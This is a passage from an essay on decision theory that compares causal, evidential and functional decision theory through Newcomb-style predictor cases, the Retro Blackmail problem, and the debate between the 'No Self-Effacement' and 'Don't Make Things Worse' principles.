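| Takes one box in both games | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The rewrite is worth $979,000 to her. She could have made herself a one-boxer in both games, but on Monday she thinks that would be a mistake. She believes Sunday's predictor foresaw that she would two-box, so she gives that predictor's box only a 1% chance of being full. She therefore values one-boxing there at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. A rewrite covering both games would be worth $978,000 to her, $1,000 less than the one she chooses. Yet people who take one box in both games average $1,980,000. The disagreement about which boxes to take also applies to which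 rewrite to choose.

CDT doesn't recommend every change that would make a causal decision theorist behave more like an evidential one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her two binding commitments. The first, offered before the predictor makes its prediction, is to take only one box. The second is to give up smoking in the case where a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer. She would gladly accept the first and reject the second, because only the first affects anything she cares about. They take this to show that predictors and hidden conditions differ in a way that matters to decisions, even by CDT's standard.

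Soares and Fallenstein think the rewritten agent's weakness could be dangerous. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he becomes confident that the program will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it would never pay.

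If the program took that chance, the researcher could foresee this from the original code and would leave the program alone. But CDT recommends against the rewrite, because the researcher bases his prediction on the copy, and nothing the program does now can affect the copy. If the copy indicates that the program will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and paying $100 million will then be cheaper than losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein estimate that a program sure of that prediction would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten. So the researcher releases the virus and collects the $100 million.

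People have no original source code to steal, but a predictor who studied someone's genes and childhood would be in much the same position as the researcher. No resolution that person made as an adult would causally affect the prediction.

### Can a correct theory advise against itself?

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) argues that a theory that fails the test cannot be correct. Suppose a theory is correct, so that the options it permits are exactly the rational ones, but it forbids people to use it. Then it would be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right answer about what is rational. Pettigrew thinks this is absurd, at least for an ideal agent who has no trouble working out what the theory says.

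He also thinks this test is fairer than the usual practice of finding a case where a theory does badly. Take Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Someone who follows it is offered either 1 for certain or a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She takes the 1. She is then offered either another 1 for certain or a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't rain. She takes the 1 again and ends up with 2, although the two bets together would have given her 3 whatever the weather. But a theory that does badly in one case may make up for it in others, and weighing its performance across cases is itself a job for a decision theory. Pettigrew therefore uses each theory's own method to weigh its performance, so as not to beg the question against it.

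Maximin passes this test because all theories have the same worst case. A follower of any theory might face a choice in which every option yields the minimum. A theory that permits everything also passes, since it permits its own use. Pettigrew therefore accepts that passing doesn't prove a theory correct. He finds that a standard version of expected utility theory passes, while a leading theory for risk-sensitive people fails, as do nearly all the theories he examines for people with imprecise credences.

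He assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses, so his calculations leave out predictors. His general argument would still apply to CDT, but predictors make it much less convincing. When a predictor is coming, using a theory has effects beyond the choices it leads to. A causal decision theorist can say that CDT gives the right verdict about every act, but that it is irrational to keep using it on Monday because Tuesday's predictor will see her using it and leave the box empty. She objects to the effect of being a two-boxer, and that effect is no reason to doubt that two-boxing is right.

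Some exception like this is necessary. Pruss's madman, who tortures everyone who holds the correct principle, could make almost any theory advise its followers to abandon that theory, and that can't be enough to refute all those theories. So anyone who uses self-recommendation as a test of truth must limit it to fair problems, and philosophers already disagree about which problems are fair.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems, saying that, as far as they know, FDT never recommends its own replacement in one. Their example is another blackmailer, who has a program that will publish something damaging to both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that her victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once the blackmail letter arrives, so they are the ones who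 get letters. They would gladly have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses to pay. Suppose the blackmailer has a probability *e* of wrongly predicting that someone like Fiona will pay. On average, refusing costs her *e* × $1,000,000 and being a payer costs her $1,000, so she refuses as long as *e* is below 0.1%. Even after getting a letter, she doesn't wish she could briefly follow CDT, because she reasons that if FDT allowed such lapses, its followers would get more letters.

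This shows that FDT is self-consistent here, but it doesn't show that Fiona is right, because she judges FDT by the hypotheticals that FDT tells her to use. A causal decision theorist holding the same letter would say that Fiona could save $999,000 by paying.

### An argument with two rival premises

In an online discussion in 2019, a participant with some sympathy for CDT tried to find exactly where the argument from self-recommendation needs an extra assumption. He relied on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, and set the argument out roughly like this:

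1. Over a lifetime, people who use CDT as their decision procedure can expect to do less well than people who use certain other procedures.
2. People should use whichever procedure they can expect to do best with over a lifetime.
3. So people shouldn't use CDT as their procedure.
4. If people shouldn't use a criterion as their procedure, it isn't the correct criterion.
5. So CDT isn't the correct criterion.

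Step 2 leaves open whether to calculate expectations causally. This makes little difference to step 3 if predictors are coming, because even on a causal calculation the woman in the example should rewrite herself on Monday. Many causal decision theorists would accept everything up to that point.

The argument therefore depends on step 4, which the participant called "No Self-Effacement". He rejected it in favour of "Don't Make Things Worse", the principle that a decision can't be rational if it would definitely make things worse.

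The Monday rewrite brings the two principles into conflict. After Tuesday's predictor has scanned the rewritten woman and filled the boxes, she leaves the thousand behind. On the causal view, this choice definitely leaves her $1,000 worse off, so it is irrational according to Don't Make Things Worse. But it was rational to adopt the procedure that led to the choice, and No Self-Effacement implies that if it is rational to commit to a procedure, the choices it produces are rational too. Anyone who agrees that the rewrite was rational, and that leaving the thousand makes things worse, has to give up one of the principles.

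### The case for No Self-Effacement

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct theory should endorse its own use. They count it in CDT's favour that it can be used to identify its own flaws, but they don't think a theory is a strong candidate for the correct account of rationality if it recommends that people stop using it as soon as possible. They prefer to call a procedure "rational" only if the best theory endorses it.

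They also ask what we would hope for someone else. Everyone can agree that learning a beloved daughter follows FDT would be good news, because its followers get more of what they want. If some other theory were correct, her parents might have to hide the decision theory textbooks from her in case she came to believe the correct theory and did worse in life.

That would be odd, but a causal decision theorist can accept it. She should hide the textbook until the predictor has scanned her daughter, then hand it over. Reading the textbook early may be harmful even if the book is correct, just as knowing a secret can be harmful when the secret police are looking for it. On this view, the parents have a practical reason to keep their daughter from believing CDT, but no evidence that it is false.

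On Preston Greene's "success-first" view, that practical reason would also be evidence that a theory is correct. Greene compares decision theorists to engineers who invent methods and scientists who test them, as pharmaceutical researchers test which drugs treat a disease. A method counts as rational if it effectively brings about what matters. He doesn't think this criterion vindicates EDT, because its followers get rich in the standard version of Newcomb's problem but not in the version with transparent boxes.

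According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the 2018 collection containing Greene's chapter, most of the contributors take the orthodox position that we should primarily judge a person's choices as rational or irrational. Greene and the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou are among those who explore the alternative of starting with people's dispositions to choose. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene observes that standard decision theory treats the moment of decision as special. A success-first theorist can ask why the woman's calculation in front of the boxes should overrule the one she made on Monday, when she had the same goals and could consider the whole week ahead.

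### The case for Don't Make Things Worse

Some causal decision theorists accept that abandoning CDT is rational by CDT's own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares name two: Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and James Joyce, in a 2015 conversation. Both hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. It is rational for the woman to arrange on Monday to leave the thousand, and irrational for her to leave it later in the week. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different acts, done at different times and with different effects.

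The participant who set out the argument defended a similar position with a version of the Bomb case. Suppose a predictor who is almost never wrong puts a million dollars in a transparent box if she expects you to open it, and otherwise puts a bomb there. He thought it would be rational to take a pill beforehand that made you someone who would open the box whatever you saw inside, but that if you then saw a bomb, opening the box would be deeply irrational. He didn't find it strange that a person could rationally commit herself to acting irrationally later. He also pointed out that ethicists seldom reject utilitarianism just because it may advise people against reasoning as utilitarians.

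His opponents replied that CDT's implications take away much of its appeal. People like it because it never recommends throwing money away, but it recommends adopting a procedure that does so in front of Tuesday's boxes and still earns less than consistent one-boxing. Another participant suggested that the original intuition may be less specific than causal decision theorists suppose. "A rational person wouldn't do something that definitely makes things worse" sounds about as plausible as the claim about rational acts, yet CDT recommends that she become someone who would do exactly that.

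This is a good reason to trust the intuition a little less. It isn't decisive, because some people find the principle about acts much more convincing than any principle about people or policies, and the participant said he was one of them.

### What each side takes for granted

Whether an act violates Don't Make Things Worse depends on what it is compared with. Causal decision theorists compare leaving the thousand with what would have happened if the woman had taken it and the opaque box's contents had stayed the same. Fiona would say that if she had taken it, the box would probably have been empty, so leaving the thousand didn't make things worse. With opaque boxes, then, the principle supports two-boxing only for people who already compare options causally.

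It is harder for Fiona to say this when she can see the million, so the principle is a better argument against one-boxing with transparent boxes than against one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem. An evidential decision theorist can accept the principle whenever she can see what each act will get her, and still take one box when she can't.

The other side has to say what counts as success. One participant in the 2019 discussion objected that the Monday rewrite earns less than FDT would. By a causal calculation it doesn't, because nothing else the woman could do on Monday would bring about a better result. The objection works only if Sunday's prediction can vary with the rewrite she chooses, and anyone who allows that has already given up CDT. The objector wanted to avoid this problem by counting what people actually get on average rather than what they can expect to get. But Lewis never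 disputed that one-boxers get more money, only that this shows which act is rational.

Success-first theorists can escape the circle by defining rationality as whatever method gets people the most of what they value. No Self-Effacement is then nearly true by definition. But a causal decision theorist can accept all their claims about which methods are effective and still use "rational" to mean something else. Much of the disagreement would then be about a word, although the two sides would still choose differently when faced with Sunday's boxes.

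No Self-Effacement also doesn't by itself imply one-boxing. The woman's rewritten procedure seems to pass the test that CDT failed, because it evaluates everything by what causal reasoning on Monday would have chosen, and by that standard she never has a reason to change it again. If passing the test were enough, she could sincerely believe that it is rational to take one box from a predictor who scanned her on Tuesday and two from a predictor who scanned her on Sunday. Hardly anyone would accept a theory of rationality that depends so much on what she happened to be able to do on a particular Monday. To reject it in favour of one-boxing in both games, she needs a further reason to think that Sunday's prediction should count as depending on her choice, or that a choice can be rational because of what it indicates.
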